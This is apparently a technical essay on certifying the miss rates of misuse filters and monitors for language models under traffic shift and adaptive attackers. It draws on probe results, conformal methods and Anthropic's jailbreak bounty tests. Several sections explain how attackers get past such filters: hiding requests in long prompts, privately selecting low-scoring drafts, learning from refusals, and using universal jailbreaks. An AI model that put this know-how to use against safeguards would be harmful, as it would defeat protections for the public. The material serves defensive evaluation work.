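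| Attack data | Selected probe | Plain attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 8.58% | 9.98% | 8.58% |
| Long prompts | 3.03% | 87.88% | 6.06% |
| Several turns of conversation | 26.25% | 35.91% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 2.40% | 8.74% |
| Automated red-teaming | 42.46% | 43.39% | 20.65% |

The three filters look interchangeable on short prompts. On long prompts, which hide a harmful request among whole repositories of code, the plain probe misses almost nine attacks in ten. It scores a prompt by a weighted average over all the tokens, and a few harmful tokens can have little effect on an average over hundreds of thousands. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so the harmless code dilutes the signal much less. The paper gives two different counts for the long attacks, 1,718 and 436, but with either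 count the gap between 3% and 88% is too large to be due to chance.

Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because they offer more chances for a harmless token to score high. One variant that took the maximum over single tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of long benign prompts, compared with 1.1% of short ones.

Training on long prompts was another option. It cut the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks to 1.34% but made training 22 times as expensive. The training data contained only 41 attacks in multi-turn conversations, which may partly explain why the selected probe misses a quarter of such attacks.

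Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as a story to produce the automated red-teaming data. Those prompts and the jailbreaks are partly examples of inputs chosen to evade a filter. But ordinary users also write long prompts and have long conversations, so traffic can shift towards longer inputs without an attacker.

A simultaneous bound doesn't help when traffic shifts. With the 918 short test prompts the paper lists, the DKW bound for the selected probe is 12.6%. It covers every threshold for short prompts, but the miss rate on conversations is twice as high. Unfamiliar inputs aren't always harder for the filter, since the selected probe misses long attacks and jailbreaks less often than plain short attacks.

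Anthropic's classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content, according to *Clio* (2024), which describes a system for grouping conversations by topic while protecting users' privacy. A test set without translations would not have revealed these misses.

A new version of the underlying model can change the scores even if users' requests stay the same. Its internal activations differ from the old version's, so the developer normally has to train a new probe. If the filter scores only inputs, the operator can then run the old evaluation prompts through the new model and compute a new bound, provided nobody used those prompts in training. A filter that scores replies also needs new replies, and some of these may need new labels because the new model may refuse a request that the old one answered.

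### How far the miss rate can rise

Let M₀(t) be the miss rate on the harmful traffic behind the evaluation set and M₁(t) the miss rate on current harmful traffic. If D is the largest value of M₁(t) − M₀(t) over all thresholds, then

M₁(t) ≤ M₀(t) + D for every t.

This follows from the definition of D and can be combined with any simultaneous bound. For the invented filter at a threshold of 0.5, the Berk-Jones bound was 7.7%. If D is at most 3 percentage points, the bound for current traffic is 10.7%, and the operator can still choose the threshold after the evaluation. The bound depends only on the scores, so harmful requests could switch entirely from English to Ukrainian without affecting it, as long as they scored the same.

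The difficulty is finding D. Estimating it takes a sample of current harmful traffic, and an operator who has one can compute a bound from that sample directly, without the old data. D is more useful when the operator can limit it by argument. Suppose at most 5% of current harmful traffic is of a new kind and the rest is distributed as before. In the worst case the filter misses everything new, and the bound becomes

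0.95 × 7.7% + 5% = 12.3%.

Another bound limits how much more common any input becomes. Let v(x) be the number of times as common input x is in current harmful traffic as in the old. The current miss rate is then an average over the old traffic in which each missed input counts v(x) times:

M₁(t) = E₀[v(x) × (1 if x scores below t, 0 if not)].

Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, builds on the same identity. If v(x) is never above G, each miss counts at most G times, so

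M₁(t) ≤ G × M₀(t) for every t.

With 1,000 harmful examples, no misses and 20 ranks named in advance, the bound on M₀ was 0.6%. If no harmful input has become more than ten times as common, the current miss rate is at most 6%. This guarantee is strong for a tenfold shift because the starting bound was very low. For the invented filter at 0.5, the same shift turns 7.7% into 77%.

An operator who wants a 5% miss-rate limit to hold after a tenfold shift has to certify 0.5% beforehand. With no misses, this takes 598 examples for a single rank, 1,196 for 20 ranks and almost 60,000 for the DKW bound.

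An earlier example shows how close these bounds are to the true miss rate. A filter missed 1% of cyberattack requests and 11% of chemical ones. If the 1,000 evaluation examples contain 800 cyberattack requests and 200 chemical ones, the filter misses 8 + 22 = 30 of them, or 3%. Suppose the chemical share of harmful traffic then grows from 20% to 60%. The miss rate becomes 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 11% = 7%. Chemical requests are now three times as common, so G is 3 and the bound is 9%.

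Inputs that could not have occurred in the evaluation have no finite G. The operator can treat them separately, as with D. If 1% of harmful traffic is new and the rest has shifted at most tenfold, the limit on the miss rate is 0.99 × 6% + 1%, or about 6.9%.

### Weighting the evaluation examples

An operator who knows how the mix has changed can do better than a worst-case bound. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted the conformal method to this case. They assume *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change in frequency but each input's relation to its label stays the same. For a misuse filter, the method gives each harmful evaluation example a weight equal to v(x). It then uses the highest threshold at which

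(total weight of the missed examples + weight of the new input) / (total weight of all examples + weight of the new input) ≤ α.

Counting the new input as missed serves the same purpose as the extra 1 in the ordinary conformal rule. If α is fixed in advance and the weights are correct, the filter misses a new harmful input with probability at most α, averaged over evaluations.

In the example with two kinds of request, a chemical request has weight 0.6/0.2 = 3 and a cyberattack request has weight 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The total weight is 1,000. At the current threshold, the 8 missed cyberattack requests and 22 missed chemical requests have a combined weight of 8 × 0.5 + 22 × 3 = 70. For a 5% target and a new chemical request, the rule allows a missed weight of only 47.15, so the operator has to lower the threshold. An operator using the unweighted rule, which allows 49 misses, would see only 30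 and conclude that they could raise the threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* uses two groups in the same way to explain why unweighted calibration fails when the evaluation set contains too many of the easier cases.

Tibshirani's team tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise. They created a shift by resampling the test data with known weights, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. Ordinary intervals with 90% nominal coverage contained the true value 90.2% of the time without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

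The coverage varied more from trial to trial with weighting, because a few heavily weighted examples then decide the result. A common rule of thumb measures the loss by an *effective sample size*,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

When the researchers ran the unweighted method on that many examples without a shift, the variation matched closely. For the 1,000 harmful examples above, the formula gives 1,000,000/2,000, or 500.

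The effective sample size can be too optimistic for a misuse filter. Pournaderi compared three shifts with the same effective sample size at a target error rate of 10%. The variance of the true error rate was more than twice as large when the shift favoured inputs that cause errors as when it favoured the others. The shift towards chemical requests also favours inputs that cause errors, because the filter misses a larger share of them. The weighted miss rate of 7% has a standard error of 1.35 percentage points, about the same as 360 unweighted examples would give.

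The weights are the main obstacle. To estimate them instead of using the known ones, Tibshirani's team trained classifiers to tell evaluation inputs from test inputs. If a classifier gives an input the probability q of being a test input, the weight is proportional to q/(1 − q). Coverage was 91.0% with estimated weights, but the data had only five input variables, and the true weights had exactly the form that one of the two classifiers assumed. The other classifier sometimes returned a probability of 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the team capped the probability.

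The method requires the distribution of current *harmful* inputs, but the unlabelled traffic a misuse team has for training such a classifier is almost entirely benign. A classifier trained on that traffic would learn how ordinary users' inputs have changed, and weighting the harmful examples by its output could make the bound worse.

The operator can address this problem by estimating harmful requests separately for each category. Suppose reviewers confirm 396 cyberattack requests and 534 chemical requests among this month's flags. Dividing these counts by the catch rates of 99% and 89% gives an estimated 400 and 600 harmful requests, so the estimated chemical share is 60%. This works only if the filter still catches the same proportion of harmful requests within each category. If chemical requests have moved into long conversations, the filter catches a smaller proportion of them, and the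 operator will underestimate both the chemical share and the miss rate for chemical requests.

### Weighted bounds that hold at every threshold

Sarkar and Kuchibhotla believe their simultaneous method extends to covariate shift, but they don't prove it. Other work has since made partial progress toward this extension.

*Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) proves a weighted version of the DKW inequality and uses it to bound the error rate. If no weight exceeds B, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true miss rate exceeds its target by at most

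(√(2B log(4/δ)) + 2C) × √(B/n).

Nobody has determined the value of the constant C. Even if C were zero, the margin with 1,000 examples at 95% confidence would be 28 percentage points for B = 3 and 94 for B = 10. The simple G-fold bound is better here, although it doesn't use the individual weights.

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) removes the unknown constant by giving up a guarantee that holds at all thresholds at once. As in upper-confidence-bound calibration, the operator fixes the target in advance, so the weighted curve has to be accurate at only one threshold and a single inequality is enough.

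Pournaderi's paper, from November 2026, gives a simultaneous guarantee with computable margins. The operator chooses a range of levels in advance and then does the following:

1. Multiply each example's contribution to the error of the weighted curve by an independent random number from a bell curve, and add up the results.
2. Divide the total at each level by its estimated standard deviation, and record the largest value in the range.
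3. Repeat many times, and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the number of standard deviations to allow.

The chance that any level in the range fails then approaches 5% as the evaluation set grows. The weights may be unbounded, as long as their average square is finite. Covering the whole range is only slightly harder than covering a fine grid of levels within it, because errors at neighbouring levels are closely related.

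The guarantee holds as the evaluation set grows, and that condition is its weak point for a misuse filter. The guarantee excludes levels close to zero, and large-sample approximations are least reliable when the filter has missed only a few examples. Pournaderi also bounds the approximation error for finite samples, but the bound contains another unknown constant. With 1,000 examples, 20 levels and no shift, the factor that multiplies this constant is about 3. An error in a probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at this sample size unless the constant is small.

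When the shift affects only the proportions of known categories, an operator can get an exact guarantee by simpler means. A separate DKW band for each category, each with a 2.5% chance of failure, has a margin of 4.8 percentage points for the 800 cyberattack requests and 9.6 points for the 200 chemical ones. With the chemical share at 60%, the bound at the current threshold is

0.4 × (1% + 4.8%) + 0.6 × (11% + 9.6%) = 14.7%.

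Tripling the overall DKW bound of 6.9% gives almost 21%. The category bands hold for every threshold and every mixture at once, so the operator can use next month's proportions without another correction. They hold only if the distribution of scores within each category stays the same.

A few labelled examples from current harmful traffic can test such assumptions. Pournaderi describes a test based on the largest gap between the weighted evaluation curve and the curve of the new examples. A large gap shows that the weights are wrong or that the shift involves more than the frequency of inputs, but a small gap is only weak evidence that the assumptions hold. With 1,000 evaluation examples, equal weights and 50 new examples, the test rejects at the 5% level only if the gap reaches about 20 percentage points. A test of this size could have missed Gao's mismatch on AgentDojo, where false alarms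 were about 10 points above the certified limit.

Checking only the deployed threshold is more sensitive. If the miss rate is 5%, the chance of six or more misses among 50 new attacks is 3.8%, so six misses are reasonable evidence that the rate has risen. The new attacks must come from a source other than the filter's own flags, such as fresh red-teaming or outside reports.

### Recalibration when misses go unseen

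Instead of modelling the shift, an operator could keep adjusting the threshold as results come in. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does this with a simple feedback rule. Applied to misses, it keeps a working level L, sets the threshold so that a share L of the harmful evaluation examples scores below it, and updates L after each harmful input:

L becomes L + γ(α − 1) after a miss, and L + γα after a catch.

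For a target miss rate of α = 5% and a step size of γ = 0.01, each miss lowers L by 0.95 percentage points and each catch raises it by 0.05 points. These changes cancel out when the filter misses one attack in 20.

The guarantee needs no assumption about the traffic. Adding up all the changes over T harmful inputs shows that the share missed equals

α + (first value of L − last value of L) / (γT).

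L can't fall below −γ, because the filter flags everything, and so misses nothing, while L is at or below zero. If L starts at 5%, the filter therefore misses at most 5.6% of the first 1,000 harmful inputs, however the traffic changes. This limit is an average over the whole period, though. With L at 5%, the filter could miss six attacks in a row before L fell below zero. It would then flag all traffic, including benign requests, until it had caught about 15 more attacks.

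The rule also has to be updated on every miss. Operators mostly review flagged traffic, so they see the catches but rarely the misses. If the rule is updated only on confirmed catches, L rises by 0.05 points each time and never falls. After 1,900 catches, L would reach 100% and the filter would let nearly everything through. A team would notice before then, but it could easily make a less extreme version of the same error.

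*Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) studies a closely related problem, in which the learner sees the true label only if the prediction set contains it. For a filter, this means that the operator learns that an input was harmful only if the filter flagged it. The operator can start with a low threshold and raise it gradually, using the labels of flagged inputs to work out what any higher threshold would have missed, but cannot use them to evaluate lower thresholds. The paper assumes i.i.d. data, so what the operator learned early on remains true. If the traffic shifts after the threshold has gone up, the operator won't see new attacks that score below it. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) extends this setting to data that are not i.i.d.

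Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) assume even less in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*. In each round, their method either issues a prediction set and gets no feedback on whether it was right, or requests the true label and issues no prediction. They have in mind systems where a cheap monitor handles most inputs and passes a few to a person or a stronger model.

The method collects labels in a randomly chosen fraction T^(−1/3) of T rounds. Each label shows how every candidate threshold would have done on that input. Dividing the observed rewards by the probability of collecting a label makes up for the unlabelled rounds, so each threshold's estimated total reward is correct on average. The method then picks thresholds at random, strongly favouring those with the highest estimated totals.

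The researchers tested the method on prompts from WildGuardMix. Their classifier sorted prompts into 14 classes, one safe and 13 for different risks, and they trained it only on plainly worded prompts. Its accuracy was 78.5% on 8,584 plain prompts and 59.1% on 6,404 prompts with disguised intent. The method used about 5% of the labels. Its coverage, the share of rounds in which the prediction set contained the true class, stayed above the theoretical minimum on both kinds of prompt. Adaptive conformal inference, which used every label, achieved the same coverage with modestly smaller sets.

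With 32 candidate thresholds and 6,404 prompts, the theory guarantees only that average coverage will fall no more than 25 percentage points below the chosen parameter. Guaranteeing 95% coverage would take about 840,000 rounds, even with the setting that rewards only coverage and ignores set size.

Coverage also differs from the miss rate because it counts safe prompts as well as harmful ones and requires the exact risk category, while a filter only has to detect that a prompt is harmful. The sets were also large, averaging about three labels on disguised prompts with one setting of the method, where coverage was 72%. Only one class is safe, so any set with two or more labels contains a harmful one. A filter that flagged every prompt with such a set would probably raise many false alarms.

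The labels would be much less useful than in this experiment if harmful requests were rare. Over a million rounds, the method would use 10,000 labels. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, about one of those labels would be for a harmful request. The guarantee also assumes that the stream of inputs is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover users who change their prompts in response to the filter.

### Random audits of unflagged traffic

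The most direct way to find out what a filter misses in current traffic is to have people read a random sample of unflagged items. This needs no weights and no assumption about the shift, because the sample comes from current traffic.

Bounding a small harmful share by random review takes many reviews. If reviewers read N randomly chosen unflagged items and find no harm, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share of unflagged traffic is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N. Bounding that share below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 reviews that find no harm, or 5,000 hours at a minute each. If reviewers find one harmful item, they need about 474,000 reviews for the same bound.

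Converting the harmful share of unflagged traffic into a miss rate also requires a count of the harmful requests the filter caught. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the invented filter runs at a threshold of 0.5. In a million requests it catches 96 of the 100 harmful ones, and reviewers confirm them. If an audit of 300,000 unflagged items finds no harm, it bounds the missed requests at about 10 per million, so the bound on the miss rate is 10/(96 + 10), or 9.4%. The audit would find no harm only about 30% of the time, because the four missed requests per million would put an average of 1.2 in the sample. To lower the bound to 5%, reviewers would have to read about 590,000 items without finding any harm.

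Confusing the share of unflagged comments that are violations with the miss rate, which is the share of violations that go unflagged, can make a weak filter look excellent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) used classifiers trained on Reddit comments from 2016 and 2017 to find rule violations in comments from 2020. To check for drift, the researchers read 400 random comments that scored below the threshold. They found violations in 1.25% of them, about the same as before, and called this a low false negative rate. The audit suggests that the classifiers had not got much worse, although with 400 comments the true share could be as high as 2.6%. But only roughly one flagged comment in five was a violation. If the classifiers flagged, say, 5% of all comments, the violations they caught would make up 1.0% of all comments and the ones they missed 1.2%,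 which is a miss rate of 54%.

Platforms face the same problem when they report the accuracy of their automated moderation under the European Union's Digital Services Act. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) notes that a random sample of flagged content is enough to estimate precision, but estimating recall requires a search through everything the system left up. The error must also be small relative to the share of unflagged items that are violations, which is itself very small. If that share is 1 in 1,000, estimating it to within a tenth of its value with 95% confidence takes about 380,000 reviews, and estimating it to within half takes about 15,000.

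Spending most of the reviews on items that score just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, finds more harmful items but weakens the guarantee from an audit that finds no harm. If half of the 300,000 reviews go to the top 1% of unflagged items by score, the other 99% get only 150,000, and harmful items could still make up almost 2 in 100,000 of them after a clean audit. Attacks that the filter stops detecting after a shift may well be in that group, with very low scores.

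Anthropic's researchers used Clio to search for groups of conversations that seemed concerning but that their classifiers seldom flagged. The classifiers had flagged 31% of the conversations in one group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and 60% in another about writing extreme sexual and violent fiction. Some of the unflagged conversations may have been acceptable, so these figures don't measure recall. A search like this can find a blind spot with far fewer reviews than a random audit, but it can't bound the harm in groups that nobody examined.

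A language model could read the 300,000 items and pass only the suspicious ones to people. If it recognises 90% of the harm that the filter misses, the operator either divides the bound by 0.9 or reviews about 333,000 items. The 90% has to hold for attacks that the filter missed, which are probably harder than average for the language model too.

If reviewers have labelled all the flagged traffic, the operator can also choose the threshold after the audit. In the example with a million requests, at most about 10 harmful ones score below 0.5. A threshold of 0.8 would have caught 85 of the 96 confirmed harmful requests and missed the other 11, plus the 10 or fewer that score below 0.5. The bound on the miss rate at 0.8 is 21/106, or 19.8%. The bounds at 0.5 and 0.8 rest on the same random sample, so they are true or false together and need no correction for the number of thresholds. They apply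 only to the audited month, and each later month needs its own reviews.

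## Attackers who adapt to the filter

At a threshold of 0.5, the invented filter missed 20 of its 500 harmful examples. If the filter always gives the same input the same score, anyone who gets hold of one of those 20 prompts can resend it and it will pass every time, a miss rate of 100%. The Berk-Jones bound of 7.7% is still correct, but it applies to prompts drawn from the distribution behind the evaluation set, and this attacker is repeating a prompt already known to pass.

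### Every threshold, but only one distribution

A simultaneous bound lets the operator move the threshold t, but it assumes that the distribution of harmful inputs stays the same. An attacker changes that distribution. If any harmful input scores below t, the attacker can send that input every time, which makes the miss rate 1.

An evaluation can't locate that lowest score. If a filter catches all of 1,000 harmful examples, up to 0.3% of harmful traffic could still score below the threshold, and 0.3% of everything people might write is many prompts. The limits on how far traffic can shift don't help either, because an attacker can make a very rare input millions of times as common.

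La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reflections and Fragments* that a monitor that reads conversations can have an arbitrarily small error rate on a test distribution and still be beaten with certainty by an attacker. Their example monitor labels every conversation safe, and it rarely errs because unsafe conversations are rare in the test distribution. An operator who measured the miss rate on harmful examples alone would notice the failure. But the argument also applies to a filter that catches every harmful input except one, if that input almost never appears in evaluations.

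### Selection, repetition and learning

An attacker with a private copy of the filter, or of a similar one, can score drafts at home and send only the lowest-scoring draft. If each draft independently has a 1% chance of passing, the best of 100 passes with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

The operator sees a single request and usually no flag.

An attacker without a copy of the filter can send all 100 drafts and has the same 63% chance that at least one gets through, but the operator will probably see dozens of flags. If the operator bans each account at its fifth flag, one account has a 4.9% chance of success, and the attacker needs 20 accounts to get back to 63%. Bans hinder repeated attempts but don't affect an attacker who uses a copy to select drafts privately.

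To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts below 5%, a filter needs a miss rate of about 0.05%. To certify that rate at a single threshold fixed in advance, the operator must test the filter on 5,841 harmful examples and find no misses.

One person's attempts to get past a filter are rarely independent. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1% if the filter either catches all of them or misses all of them, and 100% if it always misses exactly one. Attackers who vary their approach are trying to avoid the first case.

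Attackers also learn from refusals. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 0.1% chance of passing, and the attacker learns enough from each refusal to raise the next attempt's chance by 0.1 percentage points. The chance of success within 50 attempts is then 73%, compared with 4.9% for an attacker who learns nothing. A fixed miss rate per request can't describe this attacker. The online guarantee of Skalse and colleagues doesn't apply either, because it requires a stream of inputs fixed in advance.

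A safeguard's failure rate depends on who is attacking it. La Malfa's team measured how much training helps an attacker, using two copies of a language model as attacker and defender, with no separate filter. With Qwen3.6, the untrained attacker succeeded 17% of the time on held-out harmful goals. After training in simulated attacks, it succeeded 29% of the time against the unchanged defender. With Gemma 4, the rate rose from 63% to 74%.

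### Whether red-team data are adversarial enough

Evaluation sets often come from red-teaming, so their examples are already adversarial, which partly addresses the problem of attackers who adapt. Google DeepMind's selected probe missed 42% of automated red-team prompts but only 9% of ordinary short attacks, so an operator who left out red-team data would get a far too optimistic bound on the miss rate.

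A red-team data set records attacks on one system. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the prompts from their red-teaming programme against several configurations. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with ordinary safety training. Adding an input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. An improved system did better still, but the researchers warn that this result may not be fully representative, because the red-teamers had never targeted that system. They would have sent different prompts if they had.

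Even for the system they did target, 0.5% is a poor guide to what a successful attacker can do. It averages over every prompt people sent while searching for an attack, including all their failures. Many of these prompts were no longer much of a threat. The researchers think even the unprotected model scored only 16% because testers had altered the questions so much to get past the safeguards. Yet nine of the testers' reports contained substantive answers to more than six of the ten forbidden questions. Someone who reused one of those nine attacks would succeed far more often than 0.5% of the time.

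Choosing the threshold after the evaluation adds a further difficulty, because testers adapt their attacks to the threshold in use. Suppose they attack a filter that runs at 0.5 and stop once they have a harmful prompt that scores 0.48. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch this prompt and every other recorded one like it, and a simultaneous bound at 0.4 would be correct for the recorded prompts. But if the filter had been running at 0.4 during the test, the testers would have kept going until a prompt scored below 0.4. The evaluation sampled only the attacks that testers produce against a threshold of 0.5, so the operator needs new red-teaming at 0.4 to find out how the filter does there.

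### Red-teaming results for Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma's team describe Anthropic's first large test, which used a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in some domain. The test had ten questions, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on them (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

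Attackers submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. One report seemed to, but the researchers traced it to a deployment error that released some text after the classifier had flagged it. A bound on the classifier's miss rate wouldn't cover such an error.

In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of the four used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal, and another used one that it called borderline.

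Cunningham and colleagues report on four later systems, each also tested with eight questions. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets more than five questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The last column counts attacks that did this for all eight.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Universal jailbreaks in bounty programme |
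|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Single classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Final system, with a probe as first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The red-teaming of the final system took an estimated 1,736 hours.

Paid testers found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade in more than half a million queries, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paper reports no such finding for the final system, but the cascade's record is a good reason not to treat the final system's count of zero as proof that no universal jailbreak exists.

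Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary from January 2026, mentions only one universal jailbreak against the first generation, presumably the one from the public demo. The four universal jailbreaks in the table come from the paper's own test of a first-generation type of system.

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. If queries were as likely to find a vulnerability in the final system as in the oldest, there would still be a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems would be in the final one. The test conditions also differed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, and paid more for universal attacks.

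### Why these figures measure search effort

The final system's rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries is the number of distinct attacks found, divided by all the queries people sent while looking for them, so it does not mean that the system misses five harmful requests in a million. An attack counts once, however many requests it is used on, and only if it works on at least six of the eight questions.

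The rate can change even if the filter doesn't. If testers sent twice as many careless queries, the rate would halve. Cunningham's team counted only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, since others might have been using the programme for free access to the model. This rule is sensible, but a different cutoff would give a different rate.

Hours of work are easier to interpret, but the figure depends on whose hours are counted. The person who found the final system's one vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it, while all the testers together spent 1,736. The four universal jailbreaks of the oldest system took an average of 27 hours, and the one against the single classifier took 100, but these figures leave out testers who gave up.

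Search effort is worth measuring in its own right, because a filter that is expensive to break will stop people with little money or patience. The research organisation FAR.AI compares models by how much a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300 in tests covering chemical, biological and cyber attacks, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. But if someone publishes a successful attack, others can use it without having to search for one themselves.

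### Guarantees against small changes to an input

An ordinary conformal guarantee breaks when someone adds noise to an image, even noise too faint to see (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025, *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*). *Robust conformal prediction* extends the guarantee to every altered input within a stated distance r of the original.

Their method adds random noise to each calibration input and each new input before scoring it. The noise makes the chance of a catch change slowly as the input moves. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the filter catches a share β of unaltered harmful inputs, then it catches at least

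Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ)

of altered ones, where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve. The operator calibrates at a stricter level to make up the difference.

For a 5% miss rate and changes of size up to r = σ, the stricter level is 0.41%. With 1,000 harmful examples, the filter may miss only 3 of them, while the ordinary conformal rule allows 49. For r = 2σ, the operator needs about 7,500 harmful examples before the rule permits any threshold other than one that flags everything. More noise would reduce r/σ but also make the scores less informative.

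This protection fits images much better than it fits requests to a language model. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes guarantees of this type as covering additive perturbations, meaning numbers added to the input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states the guarantee for all inputs within a fixed distance of the original. For text, a guarantee could instead cover a limited number of replaced words, but an attacker who rewords or translates a request can change every word and still ask for the same thing.

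The guarantee covers an attacker who alters a prompt within the permitted distance, but not one who also chooses which prompt to start from, because it assumes that the original input is exchangeable with the calibration examples. It is also an average over the random noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that an adversary can break it if the noise is fixed, so the filter has to draw fresh noise for every request. But fresh noise gives an attacker another chance each time they resubmit a prompt. A prompt that passes 5% of the time has a 51% chance of getting through at least once in 14 tries.

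### Monitors with a worst-case error rate

La Malfa's team proves a guarantee against attackers who adapt in any way. They define the monitor's false-negative rate as the highest probability that it classifies a conversation as safe, taken over all conversations that are unsafe to answer. If that rate is d, an attacker succeeds in a conversation of N turns with probability at most N × d. With d = 0.1% and 20 turns, the limit is 2%.

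When refusing every message causes no harm, an attack can succeed only if the monitor passes an unsafe conversation at some turn. At each turn, this happens with probability at most d, whatever the attacker has learned so far. Adding these probabilities over all turns proves the limit.

The value of d is hard to determine. The probability comes only from the monitor's own randomness, so for a filter that always gives the same input the same score, d is 1 if the filter misses any unsafe conversation and 0 otherwise. The invented filter had 20 misses at a threshold of 0.5, so its d is 1, and under the theorem the attacker could then succeed every time. To show that d is 0, the operator would have to rule out a miss on every possible unsafe conversation, which can't be done from a sample.

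The paper also shows that a filter has to keep track of the whole conversation. If it reads only a fixed number of recent messages, it can't in general stop every attack and still answer useful requests, because the message that makes an answer unsafe may have come earlier. Keeping the full record may not be enough, because checking it can take too much computation. If a monitor has to check whether a new message is harmful in combination with any subset of 30 earlier pieces of information, and the result for one subset can't be inferred from the results for others, it may need over a billion checks. If adding information can never make a harmful combination harmless, it only needs to check the new message once, against all 30 pieces together.

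### Counting attackers instead of prompts

An operator can bring adaptation inside the evaluation by treating each attacker as one example. The operator recruits 100 testers, gives each the same time and tools, and records only whether each succeeds. If none does, the 95% upper bound on the share of such attackers who would succeed is

1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 3.0%.

All the prompts that a tester tried, discarded or improved after a refusal belong to one example, so their number doesn't matter. The bound requires the testers to work independently, and it applies only to future attackers who resemble them.

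In Anthropic's first programme, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak, so the same calculation gives a bound of 1.6% for people who spend an average of 26 hours. In the public demo, four of 339 participants got through all eight questions, which gives a bound of 2.7% for people who spend an average of 11 hours. Both bounds are rough because participants chose how long to work and may have exchanged ideas. The demo's 339 is also the number of people who passed the first question, so it may leave out those who failed it.

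Real attackers could be stronger or weaker than these testers. Sharma's team acknowledge that their testers represent only some possible adversaries, and that larger rewards might have produced better attacks. A state laboratory with a year to work could find attacks that a volunteer with 26 hours would miss. But participants in the demo learned immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the demo, whereas in normal operation it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses.

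Automated attackers make large tests easier to run, but a larger test doesn't necessarily contain more units. La Malfa's team reports that OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red through self-play. A hundred runs of one such attacker would show how often it succeeds but reveal little about a different attacker, just as a hundred requests in one template reveal little about a new template.

A 3% bound is also weak protection when a single success is enough. If 3% of attackers can break the filter, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the next 100 will, and that person may share the method. After n testers have all failed, the operator may want to claim that none of the next m attackers will succeed. If testers and attackers are exchangeable, this claim can be wrong with probability up to m/(n + m). The worst case is that exactly one of the n + m people can break the filter, since that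 person may be among the m attackers. At 95% confidence, 100 testers who all fail support the claim for only the next five attackers. Supporting it for the next 100 would take 1,900 testers, or about 49,000 hours of work at 26 hours each.

The filter must also stay frozen. After any retraining, even one that repairs a known weakness, the operator needs new testers, and none of them can have experience with the old filter that would make them unlike future attackers. Moving the threshold raises the same problem, because the testers adapted to the old one. Suppose the operator names three thresholds in advance and assigns 100 different testers to each. If no tester succeeds, the bound is 4.0% at all three thresholds.

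The operator may be able to test only at the highest threshold under consideration and later choose any lower one. Any prompt that passes at a threshold of 0.5 also passes at 0.8, so an attacker who can break the filter at 0.5 could break it at 0.8 with the same prompt. This assumes that lowering the threshold never makes the attacker's search for such a prompt easier. That is plausible, but a filter with a lower threshold refuses more often, and attackers learn from refusals.
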